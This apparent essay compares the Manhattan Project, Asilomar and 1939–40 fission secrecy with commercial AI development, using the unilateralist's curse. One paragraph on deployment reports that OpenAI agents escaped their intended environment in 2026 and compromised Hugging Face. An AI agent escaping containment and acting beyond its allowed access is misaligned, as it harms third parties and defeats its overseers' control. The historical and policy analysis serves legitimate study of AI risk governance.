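# Small controlling communities in the Manhattan Project and at Asilomar, compared with commercial AI development

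## What it means for a small community to control a technology

Scientists in the Manhattan Project and at the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA asked whether something they were about to do could cause a disaster. People often cite these two episodes when they argue about the risks of artificial intelligence. In both, only a few people had the means to go ahead, which may explain why they asked the question in time. If so, the episodes offer little reassurance about AI, which competing companies are building in several countries.

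### The two precedents

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs, with British and Canadian help, during the Second World War. The US Army took charge of it in 1942. Physicists at a secret laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs, and enormous plants in Tennessee and Washington State produced the enriched uranium and plutonium for them. On July 16, 1945, the project set off its first bomb in the New Mexico desert, in the Trinity test. That August, the United States dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki. Some of the physicists had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Horgan that it was clear before the test that this would not happen (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

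Recombinant DNA is DNA made in the laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg meant to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, but shelved the plan after another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected. Then a much easier method of joining DNA appeared, and in July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Everyone observed it, including people who thought it unnecessary. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, and agreed that the work could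 resume under safety rules.

The same two cases keep coming up because there are few others to cite. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, covers only five cases, one of which is AI. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI safety, had called for AI companies to repeat the kind of calculation that preceded Trinity. In a remark on the website of CSET, the Georgetown University research center he then directed, Jason Matheny also used Trinity to argue for assessing risks beforehand. He wrongly placed the calculations after the test; by Bethe's account, they came before it.

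Asilomar has had more imitators. AI researchers met at the same conference center in 2017 to write principles for their field, and they chose the venue deliberately, according to Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*. *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, introduced a study meant to check whether the scientists at the original meeting really had seen a danger early and headed it off. Critics still have doubts, and an article that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted for the fiftieth anniversary calls the meeting "near-mythic."

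### Controllers and workers

A small controlling community is a group whose members are few enough to confer and whose agreement is enough to stop or permit a technology's use. Many more people may work on the technology without controlling it. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Most of them did not know what they were making, because the Army enforced compartmentalization, the rule that each worker learns only what their task requires. A machinist in Tennessee could not have stopped the project by quitting. According to AI Impacts, "a relatively small number of scientists and government officials" probably assessed the danger to the atmosphere and decided what to do about it.

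A field can also be tiny and have no controlling community. Another of the five cases in AI Impacts' survey concerns the researchers who search for signals from extraterrestrials. Around 2005, some of them became keen on sending messages as well. Others feared attracting something hostile and called for a conference first. In 2007 a committee drafted principles that would have left the decision to an international body, but the principles never took effect. The two sides debated at meetings in 2010 and 2015 without reaching agreement, and at least one more message went out, in 2017. Although the researchers could easily confer, the objectors couldn't stop the others, because anyone with a powerful enough transmitter could send a message without their help.

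Recombinant DNA is a less clear case than the bomb. In *The Asilomar Conference*, published by MIRI, Grace (2015) finds small groups in control at two levels. The five organizers had the authority to write the recommendations whether or not the participants agreed, and the participants were deciding for a society that had little say. But neither group could have physically stopped a laboratory in another country. They look like a controlling community mainly because other scientists went along with their decisions.

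If "control" just means that people complied, then the claim that small controlling communities can stop a technology is true by definition, and the precedents are not evidence for it. A test of the claim should therefore identify who had the materials, skills and money before looking at what happened.

### What counts as deployment

Deployment here means the first step that exposes people to the hazard. Software companies often use the word more narrowly, for a release to customers, but comparing AI with bombs and bacteria requires the broader meaning.

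For a bomb, the dangerous step is detonation, even in a test. If a nuclear explosion could have ignited the atmosphere, as some physicists feared, the Trinity test would have been enough to do it. For recombinant DNA, the dangerous step is the experiment, because the worry was that a new microbe would infect someone in the laboratory and spread from there. In 1972 Berg had made the recombinant molecule but stopped before putting it into a living bacterium. For an AI model, the dangerous step is deployment, which includes use inside the company that made it.

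The definition covers use inside the company as well as sales to customers, because a technology can cause harm outside the company without being released. AI companies run their models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment in the summer of 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence.

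Some people inside the companies make a similar point about regulation. In July 2026, employees of several AI developers published "Pacing the Frontier," a statement about building the means to slow AI development. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the comments they left with their signatures under the same title, *Pacing the Frontier*. In these comments, Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems, beyond independent scrutiny. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, asked for more openness about "internal deployment."

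Under the broad definition, running an AI model counts as using it, even if the purpose is to test it. The physicists could calculate what a bomb would do to the air without exploding one. AI researchers, as AI Impacts notes, have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction, so much of what anyone knows about a model comes from running it. The biologists of the 1970s also lacked the theory to calculate their risks, so they relied on physical barriers and on organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. An AI company that tests a model in a sealed-off computer system is also relying on containment, which works only if the system stays sealed.

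### Where control comes from

A few people can come to control a technology because it is kept secret, because the state owns the scarce resources needed to develop it, or because a profession governs itself with its funders' support.

Secrecy works because people cannot build or object to a technology they do not know about. The public did not learn of the danger to the atmosphere until many years after Trinity. State ownership works even once the science is widely known. In 1945 the US government owned the only plants in the world that could produce enough material for a bomb. Self-government needs more cooperation. After Asilomar, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the relevant American research, made the new safety rules a condition of its grants.

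How a small community loses control of a technology depends on whether it relies on secrecy, production plants or funding. Other people can rediscover a secret, and another state can build its own plants. A funder can't impose rules on anyone who uses their own money, which is why many observers in the 1970s expected companies to ignore the NIH's rules.

The three also do not mix easily. The Asilomar organizers depended on public visibility. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, counts 16 journalists at the meeting, and Berg later told Grace that their presence kept it from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists." AI companies keep many secrets, but largely from one another, which protects a company's lead over its rivals without bringing those rivals under anyone's control.

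### Asking the question and enforcing the answer

A group may be able to raise a safety question without being able to enforce the answer. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier" within about a day, asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that tools for coordinating across companies and countries do not exist yet.

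Berg's committee had no power to punish anyone when it called for a halt to experiments in 1974. Eleven people signed its letter, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the easier method of joining DNA, and the signers were giving up their own experiments. Grace credits "informal social mechanisms" with most of the effect. Enforcement therefore has to include not just legal force but anything that makes a refusal effective, from a guard at the gate of a uranium plant to the prospect of being despised by one's colleagues.

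In the opposite case, a community has the power to stop a project but never asks whether it should. Such cases are harder to find in the historical record, because a question that nobody asked leaves no documents. There is reason to think they are common, though, since the people best able to stop a project tend to be the ones who most want it to go ahead. Grace reports that Pollack, who challenged Berg, said he would probably have rationalized his worry away if his own work had been at stake.

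### The claim, and two replies to it

The argument for leaving a technology in few hands is that a decision not to use it is easier to enforce. Asking whether a technology is safe protects people only if the question comes before deployment and a "no" binds everyone who could deploy it. A few people can meet, agree to hold back, and see whether the others are complying, but when many people have the technology, it takes just one to break the agreement. Suppose a technology is too dangerous to use, and each group that could use it has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. With one group, the chance that someone uses it is 5 percent. With twenty groups judging independently, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, because the most optimistic group's judgment determines whether the technology is used. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

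AI seems too widely developed for a small community to control. Klyman and Piliero point out in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that dozens of companies in many countries develop it. Most of these companies answer to investors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" concede that no lab can realistically slow down alone. On this view, people at AI companies can ask whatever they like, but their asking will not delay development.

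One reply is that the bomb test was safe because of the physics, not because a small community controlled it. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 response to an OpenAI researcher who had cited Trinity as an example of recklessness, goes through the wartime reasoning and concludes that calculations had resolved the fear of igniting the atmosphere. A hundred rival laboratories with the same equations should have got the same answer. The Manhattan Project was also not free of competition, since its scientists believed for much of the war that they were racing Germany.

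The rival explanation for the scientists' restraint at Asilomar is fear of outsiders. Lawyers at the meeting told them that if they did not act, "there would be others who would step in," as one participant recalled to Michigan Public (2025). Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* also describes scientists accepting limits partly to head off heavy legislation. Grace lists eleven factors that observers or participants thought important, including the size of the field, which is listed on the basis of a suspicion of the astronomer Martin Rees. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, explains at length why the model would fail for later controversies. He blames economic self-interest and clashes of values, and does not mention the size of the field.

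This reply seems right about the bomb but is less convincing about Asilomar. Fear of legislation explains why the scientists wanted to restrain themselves, but not how they managed it. Strangers can fear regulation just as much and still fail to agree. In a later article that Quartz summarizes, Berg said that most gene researchers of the 1970s worked in public institutions and so were able to get together and speak up, which is close to saying that they formed a community that could act.

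The other reply is that control does require a small number of controllers, and that AI has a small number, at least at its leading edge. Klyman and Piliero stress how widely AI has spread, but they grant that few actors have the computing power to build advanced models, much as few states could enrich uranium on an industrial scale. In July 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division signed the same statement, as did Anthropic's chief executive. Alex Zhao, the researcher who made the remark about Trinity, thought coordination among American labs "feasible" and was much more worried about a race with China.

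These people could fit around a table, but their agreement might not be enough to halt AI. Many models only a generation behind the best are free to download, and a pact among the leaders would not bind those who already have them. Another signatory, Stephanie Chan of Google, named antitrust law as an obstacle to any coordination between the companies. A group that did have the power to halt AI might also be unwelcome. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines signed but objected that many proposals for a pause would put the technology into a few hands.

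### Four questions

To tell these explanations apart, one has to ask the same things of each case:

1. Who could build the thing?
2. Who raised the safety question?
3. Who could say no, and by what means?
4. How long did that control last?

The order matters a little, because answering the first question before the third keeps us from mistaking compliance for proof of control. The second is separate because the person who raises the alarm may have no power, as Pollack had none over Berg's laboratory. The fourth is easy to forget, since accounts of both precedents tend to stop at the moment of success. The halt on gene splicing lasted about seven months, and the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

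## The physicists who tried to keep fission research secret, 1939 to 1940

A few physicists tried to restrict knowledge about uranium before any government thought of doing so. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process soon called fission. If each fission also released two or three new neutrons, those could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Nobody yet knew whether fission released these neutrons. Several refugee physicists from Central Europe thought that whoever found out should keep the answer from Germany.

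### An appeal to Paris

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried longest about publishing dangerous nuclear research. He thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, patented the idea, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists thought the reaction would not work, found the secrecy alien to them, and suspected Szilard of wanting money from the patent. By early 1939 Szilard was in New York without a job.

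Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Fascist Italy. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that a colleague, Isidor Rabi, carried the message and brought back Fermi's reply, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi answered that 10 percent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while he took it to mean assuming that one would happen.

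On February 2, 1939, Szilard sent a tentative letter to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris laboratory was also likely to look for the neutrons. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs and that physicists might have to stop publishing, but added that nobody had decided anything and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, and did not mention secrecy. The French therefore had a private letter from a man with no position and a sign that a Nobel laureate was racing them. No cable came, and Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot's two collaborators, later said that they took the idea to be dead: "We simply published." Their note in *Nature* in mid-March reported that fission releases neutrons.

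By then the Columbia physicists also knew that fission released neutrons. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and once the apparatus was ready, he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi's group confirmed the result by another method. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued with Fermi that the papers should be held back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority. He arranged for the journal to delay the papers.

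Then they heard about the French note. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. He also expected Joliot to agree to secrecy if the Americans stayed silent, since they could read his results and he couldn't read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

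While Pegram hesitated, Szilard and his friends put together a pact. On March 31 Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled the terms to Hans Halban, a friend on Joliot's team. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, so that the date of arrival proved who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which had also observed neutrons, agreed to hold back future papers. So did John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper.

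Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, was visiting the United States at the time. He doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and doubted even more that anyone could hide important results from military experts. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, adds that Bohr objected to scientific secrecy on principle. He still cooperated with the effort at secrecy and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to consult him before publishing anything on fission, though apparently he did not mail it at once.

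Only Joliot's team in Paris had not yet agreed to withhold publication, and in the first week of April Joliot refused. His team first cabled that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported in February that the Carnegie group had observed neutrons. Szilard replied that those neutrons, which emerge seconds after fission, were a harmless side effect, and that the Carnegie group was cooperating. In his last cable, Joliot wrote that he had studied the question and that his opinion was "to publish now."

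Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of 1945, attributes the refusal to a single letter that had reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans joined the pact. Weart, who used Joliot's papers and his colleagues' recollections, gives several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and they needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for it. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. Above all, they could hardly believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had proposed it.

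The French had selfish reasons to publish, credit and money, but it was also reasonable for them to doubt that everyone else would keep quiet, because Weisskopf's cable gave them little idea of how many others had joined the pact. Pegram was just as badly informed. He decided in favor of publication partly because Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew of the Columbia results. Pegram thought this meant they had leaked, but Szilard had told Goldhaber in confidence. The Columbia papers came out on April 15. A week later *Nature* printed a French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

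### Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans continued. Szilard and Albert Einstein had prompted President Roosevelt to appoint a committee on uranium, but when Szilard raised the issue of secrecy with the committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested only that the physicists might censor themselves.

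Some physicists had already begun withholding their work. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper on building a reactor from uranium and graphite, and asked the editor not to print it yet. This was partly a bargaining move, since by his own account he meant to publish unless the government asked him not to and took some action. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. When Anderson and Fermi finished measuring how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, Szilard suggested keeping the result private. Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard.

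In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, which might itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner agreed to delay publication. But Szilard could only stop papers he heard about, and on June 15 the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not noticed the connection with fission research. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

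Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had by then found a better method. Smyth reports that at an April meeting of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American scientific journals. The council set up a "Reference Committee" for every field of military interest, and Breit chaired its six-member subcommittee on uranium. An editor who had doubts about a paper sent it to Breit, who mailed it to the members and then told the editor whether to print it. The subcommittee let harmless papers through and passed sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. It offered their authors later publication, with the original date and a note acknowledging their public spirit.

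No law required this, but Smyth reports complete cooperation. The arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945, though by then it was little used because most American physicists had gone into war work and stopped submitting papers.

The war explains much of the difference from 1939. German armies were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. Americans who withheld their results also no longer had to fear that physicists in Paris would publish first. But Breit also had an easier task than Szilard, because he needed the agreement of a handful of editors rather than every laboratory. An experiment that took an afternoon and a gram of radium was hard to prevent, but its results reached other physicists mainly through a few journals, whose editors could refuse to publish them.

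### What the papers and the silence did abroad

According to Weart, the French estimate of April 22 led to official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson warned the government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and two Hamburg chemists, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote to the War Office on April 24. Five days later a conference in Berlin recommended securing all the uranium in the country and banning its export.

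Germany might have started its program without the French estimate, although the dates allow for a link. In *Piles of piles*, Reed (2020) traces Joos's letter to a talk that a colleague, Wilhelm Hanle, gave at Göttingen that month. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) call it common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. If Joliot had agreed to wait, he would probably have delayed the German program by months rather than years. He would also have delayed the British program, whose results later helped persuade the Americans to build a bomb in earnest.

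Fermi's graphite measurement is the secret most often thought to have affected the war. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, which was plentiful, and heavy water, which was very rare. Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's capture cross section, which expresses how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons, as 3.0 millibarns, low enough for graphite to work. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured it as 7.5 millibarns and concluded that graphite would not work. The Germans relied on heavy water instead and never obtained enough.

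Weart says that if Fermi's number had been published, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed." Reed also treats Bothe's result as an error that pushed the Germans to heavy water. But Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that Bothe was right about the graphite he tested. They simulated his experiment on a computer. He had used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which inflated his figures by about a fifth, but the Siemens graphite still absorbed far too many neutrons. It contained about seven parts per million of boron, a strong neutron absorber, and was less pure than any graphite Fermi considered.

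German scientists found this out for themselves. Hanle measured the boron in April 1941, and an Army review in February 1942 acknowledged the impurities but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. The Americans made their pure graphite from an unusually clean Pennsylvania petroleum coke. Germany had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940, and its steel industry badly needed the coke that remained.

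Withholding Fermi's figure probably did little to hinder the German program. Werner Heisenberg, its leading theorist, had already predicted 3.0 millibarns in 1939. Fermi's figure would have given Bothe a reason to suspect his sample a few months before Hanle did, but it would not have helped him get a better one. The Germans might not even have noticed the figure if it had been published. According to Ord, Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the countries that needed it seem to have missed it. Withholding Turner's idea did not keep it from the Germans either, since they reached it independently in July 1940.

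The British, meanwhile, also underrated graphite until the Americans told them of their mistake. Secrecy kept the number from friends as well as enemies.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched for recent articles on fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. According to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, he wrote to Stalin, arguing from this gap that both sides must be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union should start its own program. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, which seems too early because Breit's system only began that summer.

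Soviet scientists already knew that a chain reaction was possible when Flyorov noticed the silence. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) had argued for military work on atomic energy by citing research papers, most of them foreign. The silence Flyorov noticed was evidence that other countries were taking the possibility seriously. Breit's committee could hide the contents of a paper, but it had no way to hide that the papers had stopped. The Soviet program resumed on a modest scale in 1943, by which time spies were also reporting on the Western work.

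Weart concludes that scientists can censor themselves "under sufficiently deadly circumstances," and that doing so late may be far better than never. He is confident about what the physicists did but more cautious about what difference it made. Katja Grace, who also wrote the Asilomar study, is even more cautious in her 2015 report on Szilard. According to MIRI's summary, *New report*, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project when averaged over the ways events might have gone, but they may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI adds that nobody has separately vetted these conclusions.

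The graphite evidence supports Grace's more modest conclusion. But the summary misleadingly describes the secrecy effort as largely ending with Joliot's refusal, because Szilard's requests about graphite and plutonium, and all of Breit's system, came a year later.

### The unilateralist's curse

Joliot's refusal is a good example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several actors decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even when all the actors want only the common good.

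The arithmetic is short. Suppose that publishing would be a mistake, and that each of *n* laboratories wrongly goes ahead with probability *p*. Each one holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If they judge independently, the probability that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one publishes is everything else:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

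With *p* at 0.05, that comes to 14 percent for 3 laboratories, 64 percent for 20 and 99 percent for 100.

Bostrom and colleagues derive *p*, the chance that any one person goes ahead, from how bad the step is. Each person estimates the step's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, each person has about a 16 percent chance of going ahead by mistake. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about half, even if nobody is reckless or biased. The harm is worst when nobody can undo the step. Physicists could not unpublish a result, just as an AI company cannot recall model weights, the numbers a model learned in training, once other people have downloaded them.

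But in March 1939 only two teams, in Paris and at Columbia, were doing the decisive experiment. With *n* at 2 and *p* at 0.05, the formula gives a less than 10 percent chance that at least one would publish. The small number of laboratories made it possible to negotiate an agreement, but Joliot didn't want one. The pact failed because he was far more than 5 percent likely to publish, not because too many people could break it. Some of his reasons, such as credit and funding, fall outside the model, which assumes that everyone cares only for the common good.

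The formula also assumes that the physicists judged independently, which they did not. Many of them believed that a bomb would need tons of natural uranium and was many years off. Physicists who share a mistaken belief tend to make the same mistake, so the chance that at least one of them acts is lower than the formula gives. If they all always decided alike, it would be *p*, the chance for a single physicist, however many there were. Rivalry has the opposite effect because it raises *p*. A laboratory that expects others to publish loses credit by waiting and keeps nothing secret, so each new competitor makes the others less willing to wait. Fermi wanted to publish as soon as he heard about the French note. In 1939 rivalry seems to have had more effect than shared beliefs.

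Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies, two of which apply here. One is to share data and reasoning before acting, as Szilard and Weisskopf tried to do by cable. Another is for each person to assume that everyone else has decided against the step, and to ask whether it still looks worthwhile. In their worked example, the true values and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. Someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, for an estimate above 1.

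The last remedy is for people to keep their own opinions but let a vote, a law or a committee decide what to do. Fermi did this when he asked the journal to delay publication even though he still thought secrecy was wrong. Editors who sent papers to Breit did it routinely. The remedy did not restrain Joliot, because it only works on people who agree to defer and he had not agreed.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history is awkward for their advice, since much progress came from mavericks who defied almost everyone. In their working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) went further, admitting that their principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church, which they called embarrassing. They also worried that the principle would help groups that are already powerful, such as a cartel of mafia bosses, to act together. *The Unilateralist's "Curse"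 Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the published version, uses the concession about history against them.

They answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that some rashness did them good. That is speculative, but the objection is weaker for steps that nobody can reverse. Galileo's opponents could keep disputing his astronomy, but once the German War Office knew the neutron count, nobody could undo that.

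The opposite danger arises when everyone must consent. If each of *n* people can block something worthwhile, and each does so with probability *p*, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto held by each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. Szilard's pact had the same weakness, since it needed every laboratory to take part and Joliot alone could defeat it. A censorship committee can also suppress too much in this way. If each of the six members of Breit's subcommittee could have barred a harmless paper alone, and each had a 5 percent chance of doing so by mistake, the subcommittee would have suppressed about a quarter of the harmless papers it saw.

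## Los Alamos and the question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Breit's committee could keep papers out of journals but could not stop experiments. By the end of 1942, the US government could stop the atomic bomb project, because it paid for the work and would own every plant that made the explosive. In the summer of 1942, a few physicists it employed had asked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

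### Who could say no

*The atomic bomb* (2026), a history, dates the formal start of the Manhattan Project to August 1942. General Leslie Groves took command in September. He answered to a small Military Policy Committee led by Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, and the committee answered to the secretary of war and the president. Under Groves, Arthur Compton headed the Chicago laboratory that developed reactors to make plutonium, and Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, which opened in 1943.

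Groves or anyone above him could have ordered a test called off. But Groves would have needed a very good reason, because the project's goal of building a weapon that would end the war came from "the highest national political authority" (*The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System*, 2021). He was an engineer, and he relied on physicists such as Compton, Oppenheimer and his technical adviser Richard Tolman to tell him if the physics was dangerous.

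Ord puts the Manhattan Project's workforce at a little over 125,000 at its peak in June 1944, nearly one in every thousand Americans. The total who worked on it at some point was much higher, about 500,000, because conditions were bad and many people left. Perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 were scientists. Probably only a dozen or two people could have stopped a test on safety grounds. Some advocates of a state AI project would like to repeat this concentration of power.

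### Berkeley, summer 1942

The question of the atmosphere came up before most of this hierarchy existed. In July 1942 Oppenheimer met a few theorists at Berkeley to work out how a bomb would behave. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and five others as participants. They spent much of their time on a second, larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb. It was based on an idea Fermi had suggested to Teller in 1941, that a fission bomb might get hot enough to make nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release still more energy.

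Teller then asked what the same heat would do to the air. Nuclei carry positive charge and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, as they do in extremely hot matter. Most of the air is nitrogen, which has light nuclei. If these nuclei fused near the bomb and released enough energy to heat the air around them, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Teller raised the question while looking for light nuclei to fuse, not as part of a safety review.

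Bethe told Horgan that the suggestion "caused great excitement." Oppenheimer took a train to see his superior, Compton, who was on vacation at a lake in Michigan. The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus, dates this meeting to July 1943 and says Oppenheimer came from Los Alamos. Bethe dated it to 1942, as does *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), which says the train left from Berkeley.

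Compton later wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race. Wiescher and Langanke, drawing on Compton's memoir, write that he and Oppenheimer concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the atmosphere would not ignite. Ball writes that the two decided to continue work on the bomb while they worked out the risk.

Meanwhile Bethe, who had explained how fusion powers the sun, checked whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. He found some unjustified assumptions in Teller's work and concluded that a runaway reaction was "incredibly unlikely." By his account he quickly convinced Teller, and then Oppenheimer when he came back. Bethe said in 1982 that he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute" and would not have gone to see Compton about it. Bethe was right about the physics, but Oppenheimer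 left before he had Bethe's answer, and going to Compton was sensible given what Oppenheimer knew.

Teller said in an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded recollections, that Compton took the danger seriously enough to use it as one of the main arguments for a separate laboratory. At Los Alamos, Teller, Konopinski and a few others studied the problem again in more detail.

### The calculation in LA-602

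Their fullest argument is in Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946. The government kept it secret until the 1970s. The report compares the energy that fusion adds to hot air with the energy the air loses by radiation. A reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses.

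They began by picking the most dangerous reaction. Oxygen and the other common gases in air have more stable nuclei than nitrogen and yield little energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can combine in several ways, and the three physicists chose one that gives its energy to particles able to heat the surrounding air:

nitrogen-14 + nitrogen-14 → magnesium-24 + helium-4 + 17.7 MeV

An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of energy convenient for single nuclei; one fission releases about 200 MeV. The helium nucleus, also called an alpha particle, carries away most of the energy. Decades later Bethe remembered the products as oxygen and carbon, and Teller remembered neutrons, so neither man's memory of the details is reliable. The physicists also considered hydrogen, in case a bomb raised clouds of steam from the ocean, and found that it would add little.

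Next they needed to know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, which nobody had measured. They assumed that every collision in which the nuclei touched would cause a reaction. This gave a cross section of 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters). For comparison, the measured cross section for neutrons striking nitrogen peaked at about an eighth of a barn. In one version of the calculation, they even used 2 barns for slow nuclei, which would nearly always repel each other before touching.

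They also assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV and that all of this energy stayed where it was produced. Their stated policy was to exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure.

The losses were easier to calculate. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, which emit X-rays, called bremsstrahlung or braking radiation, when they swerve past a nucleus. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away. For any given temperature of the nuclei, the electrons settle at the temperature at which they radiate energy as fast as they receive it. The three physicists used this balance to work out how quickly the air would cool.

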